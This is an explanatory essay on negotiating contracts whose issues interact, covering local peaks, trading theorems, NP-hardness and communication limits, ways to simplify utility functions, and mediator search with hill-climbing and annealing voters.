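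It therefore helps to set every interaction to zero unless the person has a practical reason to expect one, and to keep some answers for testing. A buyer willing to answer 40 questions about 20 items could price the 20 single items, 12 likely pairs and eight larger packages. The analyst builds the graph from the first 32 answers and predicts the other eight. If the errors are larger than the gains at stake, the packages with the worst predictions show where to look for a missing interaction.

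## Why good deals are hard to find when issues interact

With a good model, each party can work out the value of any deal it considers, but the parties still have to find a deal worth signing. There may be too many deals to check, interactions can make a poor deal better than all the deals similar to it, and neither party knows the other's utility. A negotiation can have any one of these difficulties without the others.

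### Number of deals, local peaks and private values

Klein and colleagues note that a typical contract may have tens to hundreds of issues, and that just 50 yes-or-no issues give about 10¹⁵ possible deals. A computer checking a million deals a second would need almost 36 years to go through them all.

Under a weighted sum, this number is not a problem, because the parties can maximize joint value on each issue separately. They can also start from any draft and improve one issue at a time. A change that helps now will still help after the other issues change, so the parties can make the changes in any order and reach the best deal with at most 50 changes.

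When issues interact, changing one issue at a time can end at a local peak, a deal that no single change improves, even if a better deal exists. Suppose a buyer is furnishing ten rooms with a couch and a chair each. In every room, a modern pair has a joint value of 10, a classic pair 8 and a mixed pair 2. Once a room has a classic pair, replacing either piece alone lowers the value from 8 to 2, so the talks stop there. Each room can end with either matched pair, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 peaks, and the best deal is the one with modern pairs in all ten rooms. With 25 rooms, or 50 issues, there are more than 33 million peaks.

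The loss can be small even when there are many peaks. If each room is equally likely to end with either matched pair, the average result is worth 90 out of 100. The parties could also avoid the problem by settling each room as a package, unless the rooms have to match one another.

Private values make both problems worse. If the buyer's utility is a weighted sum over 50 yes-or-no issues, the seller can learn it by learning 50 numbers. If pairs of issues interact, there may be 1,275. Klein and colleagues consider learning the other side's utility impractical in such cases. They also warn against the usual tactic of starting from one's own ideal deal and conceding slowly towards the other side's. The parties then see only the deals between the two ideals, and may miss others that are better for both.

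### The one-at-a-time trap

The example of the machine and the training shows the problem with only four possible deals. Their joint values are 0 for neither item, −1 for either item alone and 4 for both. If the parties discuss the machine first, the buyer will pay at most 2 and the seller needs at least 3, so they drop it. The same happens with the training. Parties who settle one item at a time therefore end with no deal, even if both are honest and patient.

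A buyer who considers the machine and the training together might accept a loss on the machine to gain on the training later, but this is risky. Suppose the buyer pays 3.5 for the machine, which is worth only 2 without training. The training would add 8, so the seller can ask 7.5 for it. Accepting is better than keeping an idle machine, but the buyer will then have paid 11 for a package worth 10.

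Substitutes create a different trap. Suppose the first backup service costs the seller 3, as before, but the second now costs 2. The first alone has a joint value of 3, the second alone 4 and both together 2. If the draft contains the first service, adding the second lowers the joint value to 2, and dropping the first lowers it to 0. To reach 4 without passing through a worse deal, the parties have to replace the first service with the second in one step.

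### When trading one item at a time is enough

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) studies step-by-step talks in general. In its model, two or more parties each hold indivisible items and exchange them, with payments in money. Each item is an issue, and its options are the parties who could end up with it. A trade may move any number of items among any number of parties. The parties accept a trade only if everyone whose holdings change is strictly better off after payments, and nobody accepts a loss now for a later gain.

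Payments can make a trade profitable for every party if and only if the trade raises their joint value. The argument depends on this lemma. Payments cancel when you add up everyone's gains, so if each party gains, the total must rise. Conversely, if the total rises, the parties can use payments to share the increase equally. Selling the machine and training together raises the total by 4, so a price of 8 gives each side 2.

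If the parties can make every kind of trade, any sequence of profitable trades ends at the highest joint value, whatever the utilities. Tuomas Sandholm first proved this in 1998. Trading must eventually stop, because each trade raises joint value and there are only finitely many ways to divide the items. It can't stop below the maximum, because moving straight to the best division would still be a profitable trade. Early trades therefore never block the best outcome. But the last trade may have to rearrange everything, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

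When utilities are additive, parties can reach the maximum joint value by trading one item at a time. Joint value is then the sum of what each item is worth to the party that holds it. If that sum is below its maximum, some party holds an item that another party values more, and selling the item to that other party raises the sum. Two parties need at most one sale per item, because each sale moves an item to the party that values it more.

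Endriss and colleagues also cite an extension to interacting items. If every party's utility is a sum over the same separate groups, with at most k items in each, trades of up to k items are enough to reach the best deal. A buyer who wants the machine, the training and both backups can therefore reach it with trades of at most two items, as long as the seller's costs are also a sum over the same groups.

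The theorems assume that every party has enough cash. Without payments, an owner who values an item at 4 keeps it even if someone else values it at 7. Endriss and colleagues show that trades that harm nobody and help at least one party still lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome, but not necessarily to the highest joint value.

### When only a complicated trade will do

When utilities can take any form, any limit on the kind of trade allowed can keep the parties from reaching a good deal. Suppose the machine, training and power line are worth 9 to the buyer as a complete set and nothing otherwise, and each costs the seller 2. Buying one has a joint value of −2, buying two −4 and buying all three 3, so the parties have to agree on all three at once. The same problem can arise with any number of items.

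Endriss and colleagues prove more generally that for almost any trade, however many items and parties it involves, there are utilities and a starting point for which that exact trade is the only way to reach the highest joint value. The exceptions are trades that split into separate trades between different parties, such as one item going from Ann to Bob while another goes from Carol to Dan.

To prove it, they design utilities around the chosen trade:

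1. Each of the n parties gets 1 for holding exactly the items it would have after the trade.
2. Every party except one also gets 1 for holding exactly the items it has at the start. The exception is a party whose holdings the trade changes.
3. Any other set of items is worth 0 to a party.

Joint value is n − 1 at the start and n after the trade. Any other division leaves at least one party with nothing, so its joint value is at most n − 1. The chosen trade is therefore the only one that raises joint value. A small change to the construction gives the same result for utilities in which having more is never worse.

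Limiting interactions to pairs doesn't help either. Chevaleyre and colleagues give essentially this example in their work on k-additive utilities. A recording studio is worth 1 to a firm, minus 1 for each noisy machine the firm still owns. The firm has 19 of these machines, which are otherwise worthless. Another party owns the studio and values none of the items. The firm gains from a trade only if it takes the studio and hands over all 19 machines in that same trade.

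In this example, the firm loses nothing by giving up a machine, so a firm willing to accept trades that leave it no better off could hand the machines over one by one. Making each machine worth 0.01 to the firm prevents this. The firm's holdings are then worth 0.19 at the start and 1 after the full exchange, and every smaller trade leaves the firm worse off.

### No wider class of utilities keeps the guarantee

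Trades of one item are guaranteed to reach the highest joint value when utilities are additive, but not when they are general. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet (2009), in *Simple negotiation schemes for agents with simple preferences*, prove that no class in between can contain all the additive utilities and keep this guarantee. More precisely, they start from modular utilities, which are additive except that holding nothing may also have a value. If you add even one utility that is not modular, there is a negotiation in which trades of one item stop below the highest joint value.

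A utility that is not modular has two items that interact, at least for some way of settling the rest. The proof first takes the other items out of play by giving the other party very strong likes and dislikes, so that nobody can profit from moving them. It then chooses additive costs for the two remaining items, depending on the sign of the interaction:

- **Complements:** each item costs a quarter of the interaction more than it is worth alone. Buying one loses money, but buying both gains.
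- **Substitutes:** the first item costs a quarter of the interaction less than it is worth alone, and the second three quarters less. A buyer who starts with the first item needs to swap it for the second.

Applied to the first two running examples, this gives the following joint values.

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and training, costing 3.5 each | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
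| Two backups, costing 4.75 and 2.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0 |

With three or more parties, the result also covers trades between two parties, however many items they exchange. Suppose one firm owns the machine, another provides the training, and each of them values either item at 4. The total value starts at 8, falls to 6 if the buyer gets only one item, and rises to 10 if it gets both. The two owners gain nothing by trading with each other, so all three parties have to agree at the same time to reach 10.

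This is consistent with the earlier result that adding the most profitable item each time finds the best package whenever the utility is gross substitutes. The backups are gross substitutes, and that search would add the second service immediately because it starts from an empty package and always takes the largest gain. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet's guarantee, however, has to hold from every starting point and for every order of profitable trades.

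Despite the theorem, some negotiations with interactions don't get stuck. If two parties each value either of two items alone at 10 and both together at 0, one-item trades always leave them with one item each, which is the best outcome. A party also can't tell from its own utility alone whether one-item trades will be enough. Suppose one party values two items at 1 and 2 separately and 3 together, and another values any non-empty package at 5. If all parties had the first utility, or all had the second, one-item trades would be enough. When one party has the first and the other has the second, they may need to swap items.

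Checking all the utilities together is possible in principle, but Chevaleyre and colleagues show that it is NP-hard for many compact ways of writing them, including models with terms for pairs and larger groups. A related question is whether a restricted kind of trade can lead from one given division to another. *Reachability Properties in Distributed Negotiation* shows that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

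### Finding the best deal is NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and packing, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that finding the highest joint value is NP-hard even with two parties, interactions only between pairs, and one party that doesn't care about the outcome. They start from a standard puzzle, known as maximum 2-satisfiability, in which each condition says that at least one of two statements is true, and the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible. Each variable in the puzzle becomes an item, and the variable is true if the buyer gets that item. Each condition becomes a small utility that equals 1 if the deal meets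 it and 0 if not:

| Condition | Contribution to the buyer's utility |
|---|---|
| p or q | p + q − pq |
| not p, or q | 1 − p + pq |
| not p, or not q | 1 − pq |

The proof gives coefficients only for the first row. The others follow in the same way, and the puzzle needs them because without any "not", the buyer could meet every condition by taking everything.

For example, take the conditions "A or B", "not A, or B", "not B, or not C" and "A or C". Their contributions add up to 2 + A + B + C − AC − BC. The highest value is 4, which the buyer gets from A and B without C. This deal meets all four conditions. In general, the joint value of a deal equals the number of conditions it meets. A fast method for finding the best deal would therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard.

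Having many parties can make the problem hard even if each party's wishes are very simple. If every buyer wants one particular package and nothing else, the parties have to choose as many non-overlapping packages as possible, which is also NP-hard. Confirming that a deal is the best is no easier in general, because it means showing that no other deal is better.

### How much the parties have to tell each other

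The computing problem above assumes that someone knows both parties' utilities. In a negotiation, the parties have to exchange this information, and there can be too much of it to exchange even with unlimited computing power.

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2005) shows that, to find an efficient division of items, two parties with general utilities may have to exchange as much information as a full description of one party's utility. That is 2ⁿ − 1 numbers for n items, or 1,048,575 for 20 items. The proof pairs each utility with a matching utility for the other party, under which every division of the items has the same total value. For example, if a company values either backup alone at 6 and both at 7, the matching seller values either alone at 1 and both at 7, so every division is worth 7 in total.

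Suppose that two different utilities v and w, each facing its own matching partner, led to the same conversation. If the parties swapped partners, each would still say the same things, so they would choose the same division. That division must be best for both new pairs. For v with w's partner, this means that v exceeds w by at least as much on the chosen package as on any other. For w with v's partner, it means that w exceeds v by at least as much on that package as on any other. The difference between v and w is therefore the same for every package. Since both are zero for the empty package, v and w are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. Every utility therefore needs its own conversation.

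*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stresses that such limits apply even to fully cooperative parties, so bluffing is not the cause. An outsider who knows everything could propose the best deal, but convincing the parties that it is the best would require just as much information.

Even an approximately optimal deal can be hard to find. Two parties can secure at least half the highest total value by giving everything to whichever of them values the full set more. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half can require exchanging a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives a version for k parties, in which the number of bits grows exponentially in the number of items divided by k². *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (2018) proves that the one-half limit for two parties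 also holds when both utilities are sub-additive.

For two parties and 20 items, the results are as follows.

| Utilities | Exact best division | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive or gross substitutes | 20 item prices are enough to confirm it | As close as desired, with a manageable exchange |
| Submodular | At least 184,755 numbers | Half with 40 numbers; over 97.5% takes at least 184,755 bits |
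| General | At least 1,048,575 numbers | Half with two numbers; more than half takes at least 184,756 bits |

These fractions refer to the total value of all the items to whoever holds them, not to the gain from a deal. For the machine and training, the seller's cost of 3 for each item counts as the value of keeping it. With no deal the total is 6 and the maximum is 10, so the parties have 60% of the maximum before they gain anything. A guarantee of half the maximum can therefore be worthless to a buyer and a seller.

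The limits also depend on both parties having complicated utilities. If the seller's costs are additive, the seller can announce 20 costs, and the buyer can look for the package with the highest value net of cost. If issues interact only in pairs for both parties, each can write down its whole utility in 210 numbers. The parties then have little to communicate, but finding the best deal is still NP-hard, and they may refuse to reveal those numbers.

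### From worst cases to ordinary negotiations

All these theorems concern worst cases. They show that no method can guarantee a good result quickly, or with few messages, in every negotiation, but they don't show how often hard cases occur. The hard cases in the proofs are also unusual. In one, every possible division is equally good, and in another, each party's utility depends on holding exactly one of two sets of items.

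Hardness results also describe how the work grows with the number of issues, so a particular negotiation may still be small enough to solve. Twenty yes-or-no issues allow about a million deals, and a computer that has both sides' utility functions can check them all in seconds. Chevaleyre and colleagues stress that high complexity need not rule out practical use. Choosing the winning bids in an auction for packages of items is comparably hard, and they point to algorithms that do it successfully.

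Nisan and Segal show that for some probability distributions over the parties' utilities, even a good average result requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. But they don't claim that these distributions are realistic, so evidence about ordinary cases has to come from real negotiations or from simulations with plausible utilities. For example, in simulations by Klein and colleagues where pairs of issues interacted, changing one issue at a time still reached 87% of the best joint value on average.

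Ordinary negotiations can also be harder than the theorems suggest, because the theorems assume that parties make every profitable trade they can find. Endriss and colleagues note that a party may understate its interest in a trade to get a better price, and the trade may then fall through. This can happen even when two parties are trading a single item, with nothing to search for and no interacting issues.

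## Simplifying the problem before the talks

The results on search apply to the problem as the parties first set it out, with every issue separate and every link in place. Before the talks begin, a party can often simplify the problem by merging linked issues into one, averaging out the dependence to get an additive score, or splitting the problem at the few issues that connect the rest. Merging and splitting leave the value of every deal unchanged if the party has found all the links. Averaging introduces errors, so it is worth trying only when merging and splitting leave too much work.

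### Merging linked issues into packages

The factory can negotiate over the machine and the training as a single issue, equipment, with four options: neither, the machine only, the training only, or both. The joint values of these options are still 0, −1, −1 and 4.

The interaction of 6 is now inside one list of scores, where a weighted sum can represent any pattern. If the same buyer also wants data protection, the two backup services become a second merged issue, with values of 0, 6, 6 and 7. The parties can then choose the best option on each issue separately. They would choose both machine and training, for a joint value of 4, and one backup service, for a joint value of 3.

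Guides to public decision-making recommend the same step. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for analysts, gives the example of a trifle, which people enjoy for the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge rather than the amount of each. It advises combining two dependent criteria into one if the new criterion is independent of the others. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) says that revising the criteria is usually simpler than changing the formula. It also says that reluctance to state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion is a warning sign, and this is easy to notice in an interview.

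The same sign shows whether a merger has gone far enough. If the buyer cannot price the machine and training without knowing whether the factory will get a new power line, the buyer has to add the power line to the merged issue, which then has eight options. A merged issue can grow larger than the party would like. In the four-item example from Robu and Klein, the second item interacts with each of the other three, so all four have to form one issue with 16 options, even though the other three do not interact with one another. Merging works best when the issues fall into small, separate clusters.

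Merging issues can greatly increase the number of scores a party has to supply, even though the number of possible deals stays the same. If k issues have m options each, the merged issue has mᵏ options.

| Grouping of 20 issues | Scores with two options per issue | Scores with four options per issue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate issues | 40 | 80 |
| 10 pairs | 40 | 160 |
| 5 groups of four | 80 | 1,280 |
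| 4 groups of five | 128 | 4,096 |
| 2 groups of ten | 2,048 | 2,097,152 |
| One group of 20 | 1,048,576 | about 10¹² |

Pairs of yes-or-no issues need no more scores than separate issues do. A person could fill in the lists for groups of four issues if each is yes-or-no, but not if each has four options. Software can handle longer lists. NegMAS, a toolkit for simulating negotiations, has a command that collapses all the issues into one issue listing every deal. This is practical for its example of 11 prices and two conditions, new or used, which make 22 deals, but hopeless for 20 issues with four options each.

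The parties can shorten a merged list by removing packages that nobody should want. The machine alone and the training alone each lose 1, so the factory and its supplier could keep only "both" and "neither". But a removed package can become valuable if circumstances change. If the factory hires trained staff during the talks, the machine alone becomes worth 8, for a joint value of 8 − 3 = 5. That is more than the original package offered, but the machine alone is no longer on the list.

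*Multi-criteria analysis* also suggests setting a minimum acceptable level and rejecting any deal below it. If the factory insists on training, the machine adds 8 to every remaining deal and the interaction disappears. But the rule also excludes buying nothing, so if the machine becomes unavailable, the factory is left with training that costs more than it is worth.

The parties can maximize joint value one group at a time only if the groups are independent for both sides. Suppose the seller would use the same technician for the training and for the first backup service. The two groups are independent for the buyer, but the seller's costs link them, so the parties have to combine them into one issue with 16 options. The buyer can still use the smaller groups to score offers privately.

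Dropping an issue is a more drastic simplification. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, uses international cases to show that adding or removing issues can create or destroy room for agreement, and warns that unforeseen links between issues can upset such plans. If the factory and the supplier set training aside to keep the talks simple, they rule out the only deal that benefits them both.

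### Averaging the dependence away

Some linked issues have too many options to merge into a single issue. For these cases, Koen Hindriks, Catholijn Jonker and Dmytro Tykhonov proposed in 2006 replacing the party's utility function with an additive score that is most accurate near the deals the party expects to reach. Tykhonov's *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies* (2010) gives the fullest account and reports later tests.

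The method is for negotiating programs that work in two stages. The program first decides how much utility to ask for, then looks for a bid, meaning a proposed deal, that is worth that amount. The second stage is quick with a weighted sum and can be very slow when issues interact. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate m, the party's utility from the outcome it expects.
2. Choose a weighting function that gives a weight of 1 to deals worth m and smaller weights to deals worth much more or much less.
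3. For each option on an issue, calculate its average score over all the ways of settling the other issues, using these weights.
4. Compare the additive score with the true utility, especially for deals near the expected outcome.

The weight of 2 + 6p for training was based on the same idea, since it rose with the probability p that the deal would include the machine. A party that knows roughly where the talks will end can fit its score to deals near that point and accept larger errors for other deals.

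### The childcare contract

Tykhonov's example is a job candidate negotiating over x working days a week, from 0 to 5, and y days of childcare from the employer, from 0 to 3. The candidate's utility is

u = ½·[(0.01x² + 0.03xy + 0.028y²) + (−0.04x² + 0.13xy − 0.11y² + 1)]

The first bracket is the score for working days and the second is the score for childcare. Each depends on both issues. Collecting terms gives

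u = 0.5 − 0.015x² − 0.041y² + 0.08xy

so all the dependence is in the last term. The first day of childcare adds 0.36 to a five-day contract but takes 0.04 from a contract with no work. Five working days without childcare are worth only 0.125, and two days of childcare raise that to 0.76.

To estimate the expected outcome, the candidate assumes that the employer wants more work and less childcare, with a utility of ½·[x/5 + (3 − y)/3]. Tykhonov looks for an efficient deal that does not strongly favour either side and arrives at m = 0.74. Setting the two utility formulas equal gives about 0.70, at five working days and 1.8 days of childcare. A candidate who knew nothing about the employer would take the midpoint between the lowest acceptable utility, 0.37, and the highest possible, 0.96, or about 0.66.

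Because the candidate is fairly confident about the employer's wishes, the weights follow a narrow bell curve,

weight = e^(−(u − m)²/σ²)

with a spread σ of 0.19. A deal worth 0.74 has a weight of 1, a deal worth 0.5 has a weight of 0.20, and one worth 0.37 has a weight of 0.02. For a less confident party, Tykhonov recommends a flatter curve, 2u/m − u²/m², which would give the last two deals weights of 0.89 and 0.75.

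A rough version of the third step, using whole days only, shows how the averaging works. Five working days score 0.25, 0.43, 0.66 or 0.95 in contracts with 0, 1, 2 or 3 days of childcare. The weights of those four contracts are 0.00, 0.16, 0.99 and 0.27, so the weighted average is 0.69. This is close to 0.66, the correct score with two days of childcare, about the number of days the candidate expects to get.

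The same calculation goes badly wrong for "no childcare". Without childcare, only contracts with little work have utilities near 0.74, so they dominate the average, which comes to 0.94. The additive score for five working days without childcare is then ½·(0.69 + 0.94) = 0.82, although the true utility is 0.125. This is the contract an employer would most like, and it scores about as high as the deal the candidate hopes for, five working days with two days of childcare, which scores 0.81.

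Tykhonov's findings are more favourable. Errors were close to zero near the expected outcome and reached almost 0.5 only for unreasonable bids, such as those with more childcare days than working days. The whole-day calculation does not show this pattern. A party using the method should therefore check the errors on bids the other side is likely to make, as well as on those it expects to sign.

No additive score could fit the whole range closely. For a term such as 0.08xy, even the best additive score has a maximum error of one quarter of the product of the coefficient and the widths of the two ranges, which is 0.08 × 5 × 3 / 4 = 0.30. Requiring at least two days of childcare would reduce that error to 0.10. If the parties have also narrowed the talks to four or five working days, it is only 0.02, and an additive score fitted to that range is accurate enough for most purposes.

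Tykhonov ran the childcare negotiation twice with the same employer. The candidate's program searched the true utility exhaustively in the first run and used the approximation in the second. Both runs ended after four rounds with 4.5 working days and 2 days of childcare, so in this one case, with two issues, the approximation did no harm compared with a full search by the same strategy. The deal was not efficient, however. According to the two formulas, raising the work to five days would have increased the candidate's utility from 0.75 to 0.76 and the employer's from 0.62 to 0.67.

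### Rechecking bids against the true utility

Searching for a good deal is hard, but scoring a single deal is not. The method therefore uses the additive score to find a candidate bid, then calculates that bid's true utility. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it moves on to the next candidate. It also scores the other side's offers by their true utility, so it would not accept five working days without childcare by mistake.

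Later tests show that this recheck brings the approximation's results closer to those of an exhaustive search. Tykhonov simulated more than 40,000 negotiations over three to six issues, using random utilities made up of squares and products of pairs of issues. One party used the approximation, and he compared its results with those from an exhaustive search. With four issues and no recheck, the chance of a result more than 10% worse than the exhaustive search's was 19.6%. Adding a recheck with a threshold of 0.01 cut the standard deviation of the differences from 0.09 to 0.045 and brought their average close to zero.

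Tykhonov recommends a threshold of 0.02. Tighter thresholds required more searching for little improvement, and looser ones gave worse results. The final deal can still be off by more than the threshold, because errors can build up over several rounds. For ten issues, he measured only the computing effort, because an exhaustive search for comparison would have taken too long.

*Eliminating issue dependencies in complex negotiation domains*, a 2010 journal article on the method, calls it risky to use the approximation without safeguards. It also states the method's assumption that typical utilities are "near linear". Tykhonov gives one example from Raiffa's 1982 book, in which a city negotiates with its police officers. The city's utility is additive except for a small bonus that depends on how the parties settle holidays for both junior and senior officers. Merging the two holiday issues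 would capture the bonus exactly.

The utility for the couch and chair is far from linear. By symmetry, averaging gives all four pairs the same score, so only the recheck can separate good pairs from bad ones. If a program keeps rejecting its own candidate bids, the utility is probably unsuitable for averaging.

### Splitting the problem at a few connecting issues

The third way to simplify is to exploit gaps in the utility graph, the drawing that links issues that interact. If two groups of issues affect each other only through one connecting issue, the parties can fix that issue and solve the groups separately. Robu and Klein turn this into a general method for finding the deal with the highest joint value:

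1. Draw one graph for both parties, with a link wherever either party's utility has an interaction.
2. Find a small set of connecting issues whose removal breaks the graph into separate pieces.
3. For every way of settling the connecting issues, find the best way of settling each piece by itself.
4. Add up the results for each way of settling the connecting issues, and choose the highest total.

Their four-item example is small enough to work by hand. The second item connects the other three, and each item costs the seller 2.

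| | Without item 2 | With item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 2 itself | 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Adding item 1 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 5 − 2 = 0 |
| Adding item 3 | −2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Adding item 4 | −2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Highest joint value | 5 | 7 |

Without item 2, the parties should trade only item 1. With item 2, they should also trade items 3 and 4, and item 1 makes no difference. The second column has the higher total, so the highest joint value is 7.

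The saving grows quickly with the number of issues. Suppose there are 21 yes-or-no issues, and one of them connects two pieces of ten. Each piece has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settlements. A program has to evaluate both pieces twice, once for each option on the connecting issue:

2 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 4,096 evaluations

Checking every deal would mean evaluating 2²¹ = 2,097,152 deals. Merging issues would not help here, because all 21 are connected and would have to become a single issue.

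In general, with c connecting issues and pieces of p₁, …, pₖ issues, the number of evaluations is

2ᶜ × (2^p₁ + … + 2^pₖ)

Each extra connecting issue therefore doubles the number of evaluations if the pieces stay the same size. If the 21 issues had four options each, splitting the problem would reduce the evaluations from about 4.4 trillion to 8.4 million.

Unlike averaging, splitting guarantees the best deal if the graph and its values are correct. But it needs both parties' utilities in one calculation. No person could answer 4,096 questions, so the parties' software has to supply the values.

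### Results for three kinds of graph

How well a graph splits depends on the pattern of its links. Robu and Klein generated three kinds of graph, each with 50 yes-or-no issues and 50 links. In a random graph, every pair of issues is equally likely to be linked. In a small-world graph, most links join neighbouring issues and a few join distant ones. In a scale-free graph, most issues have one or two links, but a few have many.

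| Kind of graph | Connecting issues | Average number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Small-world | 4–5 | 142,336 |
| Random | 8–10 | 806,912 |

All three types of graph need far fewer evaluations than the roughly 10¹⁵ an exhaustive search would take. Scale-free graphs are the easiest because removing a few heavily linked issues leaves mostly small fragments. A contract might have this shape if dozens of technical terms each depended on the choice of software platform and hardly at all on one another.

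Dividing the graph into more pieces makes the largest piece easier to search but increases the number of connecting issues. For graphs with 1,000 issues, Robu and Klein found that about 40 pieces of roughly 25 issues each required the least work. Even then, a piece of 25 yes-or-no issues has over 33 million possible settlements, so searching 40 such pieces takes more than a billion evaluations for each way of settling the connecting issues.

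Robu and Klein ran complete searches only for scale-free graphs of up to 200 issues. For 500, 1,000 and 2,000 issues, they calculated the number of evaluations from how the graph split. For graphs of up to 10,000 issues, they measured only the number of connecting issues, which was about 2.5% of the total.

Robu and Klein conclude that scale-free negotiations over thousands or even tens of thousands of issues are manageable, but their own formula gives reason to doubt this. With 10,000 issues, 2.5% is 250 connecting issues, and the basic method would have to go through all 2²⁵⁰, or more than 10⁷⁵, of their possible settlements. They mention that splitting the problem repeatedly could reduce the work considerably, but they do not test this with so many issues.

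### Asking for values or for comparisons

These figures assume that the program uses value queries, which ask how much a package is worth to a party. Comparison queries, which ask only which of two packages a party prefers, let the parties keep their actual values private but make the search longer. The program can no longer add up both parties' gains and keep one best settlement of each piece, so it has to keep every settlement that is Pareto-efficient within the piece.

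To find the efficient settlements, the program ranks the settlements for each party and discards any that another settlement beats for both. In an illustration by Robu and Klein, three of eight settlements remain. With five pieces and three efficient settlements for each, the program would have to compare 3⁵ = 243 combinations for every way of settling the connecting issues. Some of those combinations may be inefficient as whole deals, even though each part is efficient by itself.

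The earlier figure of 4 to 5.5 times as many questions comes from tests on scale-free graphs with 20 to 100 issues. At that rate, the 60,669 evaluations in the table would become roughly 240,000 to 330,000 comparisons.

### When a real negotiation will split

The tests used favourable conditions, since all the graphs were artificial and sparse, and every link joined just two issues. Robu and Klein acknowledge that a graph in which nearly every pair of issues interacts would probably not split at all. The joint graph can also be denser than either party's own graph, because it contains the links of both.

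Robu and Klein consider scale-free graphs a likely model for real negotiations because such networks are common in areas like online commerce. But a network of websites or purchases is different from a map of which issues interact in someone's preferences. Robu and Klein provide no data on real utility graphs, so they are assuming that real preferences resemble scale-free graphs, the easiest of the three types.

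As with graphs learned from past buyers, including a doubtful link is safer than leaving it out, but here the extra link may add a connecting issue and double the work. A party can test a doubtful link by valuing as a whole the best package the program finds, then comparing that value with the model's total.

The formula also lets the parties estimate the work before they commit to the method. Suppose they have 30 yes-or-no issues, and removing three leaves three pieces of nine. The search needs 8 × 3 × 512 = 12,288 evaluations, which a computer can do almost instantly. If they have to remove 15 issues to leave three pieces of five, the search needs 32,768 × 3 × 32, or about 3.1 million evaluations. That is still far fewer than the billion or so possible deals, but only software with a complete model of both parties' utilities could evaluate that many.

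## Searching for a deal with a mediator

Splitting a utility graph requires one program to have both parties' utilities, which negotiators are often unwilling to disclose. A mediator can search with less information by proposing complete deals for the parties to vote on, or by asking each party to bid for the kinds of deal it values most and looking for bids that overlap. Researchers have tested both methods with software agents, which can answer hundreds of questions, enough to tire a person.

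### Changing one draft a clause at a time

In a single-text negotiation, the parties work on one draft instead of trading offers. A mediator proposes an agreement, the parties criticise it, and the mediator revises it. Raiffa described the procedure for human negotiators in his 1982 book, and Klein and colleagues built a simple version for two software agents.

Their contract has 100 clauses, each of which is either in or out, so there are about 10³⁰ possible contracts. Each party has its own table H of 100 × 100 random numbers between −1 and +1. If Sᵢ is 1 when clause i is in the contract and 0 when it is out, the party's utility is

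U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·Sᵢ·Sⱼ

The entries with i = j are the values of single clauses, and the others are the effects of pairs. Each pair appears twice in the sum, so the interaction between clauses i and j is Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ. All 4,950 pairs interact, so this is an extreme case of dependence. The effect of adding a clause when half of the others are already in the draft has a standard deviation of about 5.8, compared with 0.6 for the value of the clause alone.

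The search works as follows:

1. The mediator starts with a random contract.
2. It picks a clause at random and proposes adding it, or removing it if it is already there.
3. Each party votes to accept or reject the change.
4. If both accept, the changed contract becomes the new draft. Otherwise, the mediator goes back to the last contract that both accepted and tries another change.

The mediator stops after a fixed number of proposals, which Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, give as 2,500.

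The simplest voter is a hill-climber, which accepts a change only if it improves the draft for itself. Two hill-climbers reached 98% of the highest possible joint value on average when the issues were independent, and 87% when pairs of issues interacted. The interactions may not explain the whole difference, because Klein and colleagues do not say how they generated the independent utilities. If each clause had been worth a random amount between −1 and +1 to each party, two hill-climbers would have reached only about 75%. They would add the clauses they both like and remove those they both dislike, but any clause they disagreed about would stay as it was in the random starting contract.

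Such vetoes probably also cause much of the loss when the clauses are linked. Klein and colleagues report that a party that searched alone, always making the most valuable single change, reached about 97% of its best utility, so local peaks did it little harm. With two voters, few changes improve the draft for both, and these parties have no money to compensate the loser. In one typical run, the mediator found only two changes that both hill-climbers accepted. When Klein and colleagues had both hill-climbers vote for any change that raised joint value, each ended up better off than when they voted selfishly.

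### Accepting a worse draft for a while

Annealing is a search method that accepts some changes for the worse, often at first and rarely later, so that it can cross a stretch of poor deals to reach a better one. A number called the temperature, T, controls how often this happens. If a change would lower a party's utility by ΔU, an annealing voter accepts it with probability

P = min(1, e^(−ΔU/T))

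For an improvement, ΔU is negative, the exponential is greater than 1, and the party always accepts. For a loss, the probability depends on the size of the loss and the temperature:

| | T = 10 | T = 3 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1 | 90% | 72% | 14% |
| Loss of 5 | 61% | 19% | 0.005% |

The temperature falls during the talks until the annealer votes like a hill-climber. The annealer's formula in *Negotiating Complex Contracts* mistakenly has max instead of min, so a party programmed with it would accept every change. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* has the correct version.

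Klein and colleagues paired the two kinds of voter in every combination. The table shows each party's result as a share of the best it could get from any contract.

| First party | Second party | First party's result | Second party's result | Share of highest joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climber | Hill-climber | 0.73 | 0.74 | 86% |
| Hill-climber | Annealer | 0.99 | 0.51 | 86% |
| Annealer | Annealer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 98% |

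The parties want different contracts, so they cannot both get 1. The contract with the highest joint value gives them an average of about 0.86, and two annealers come close to that.

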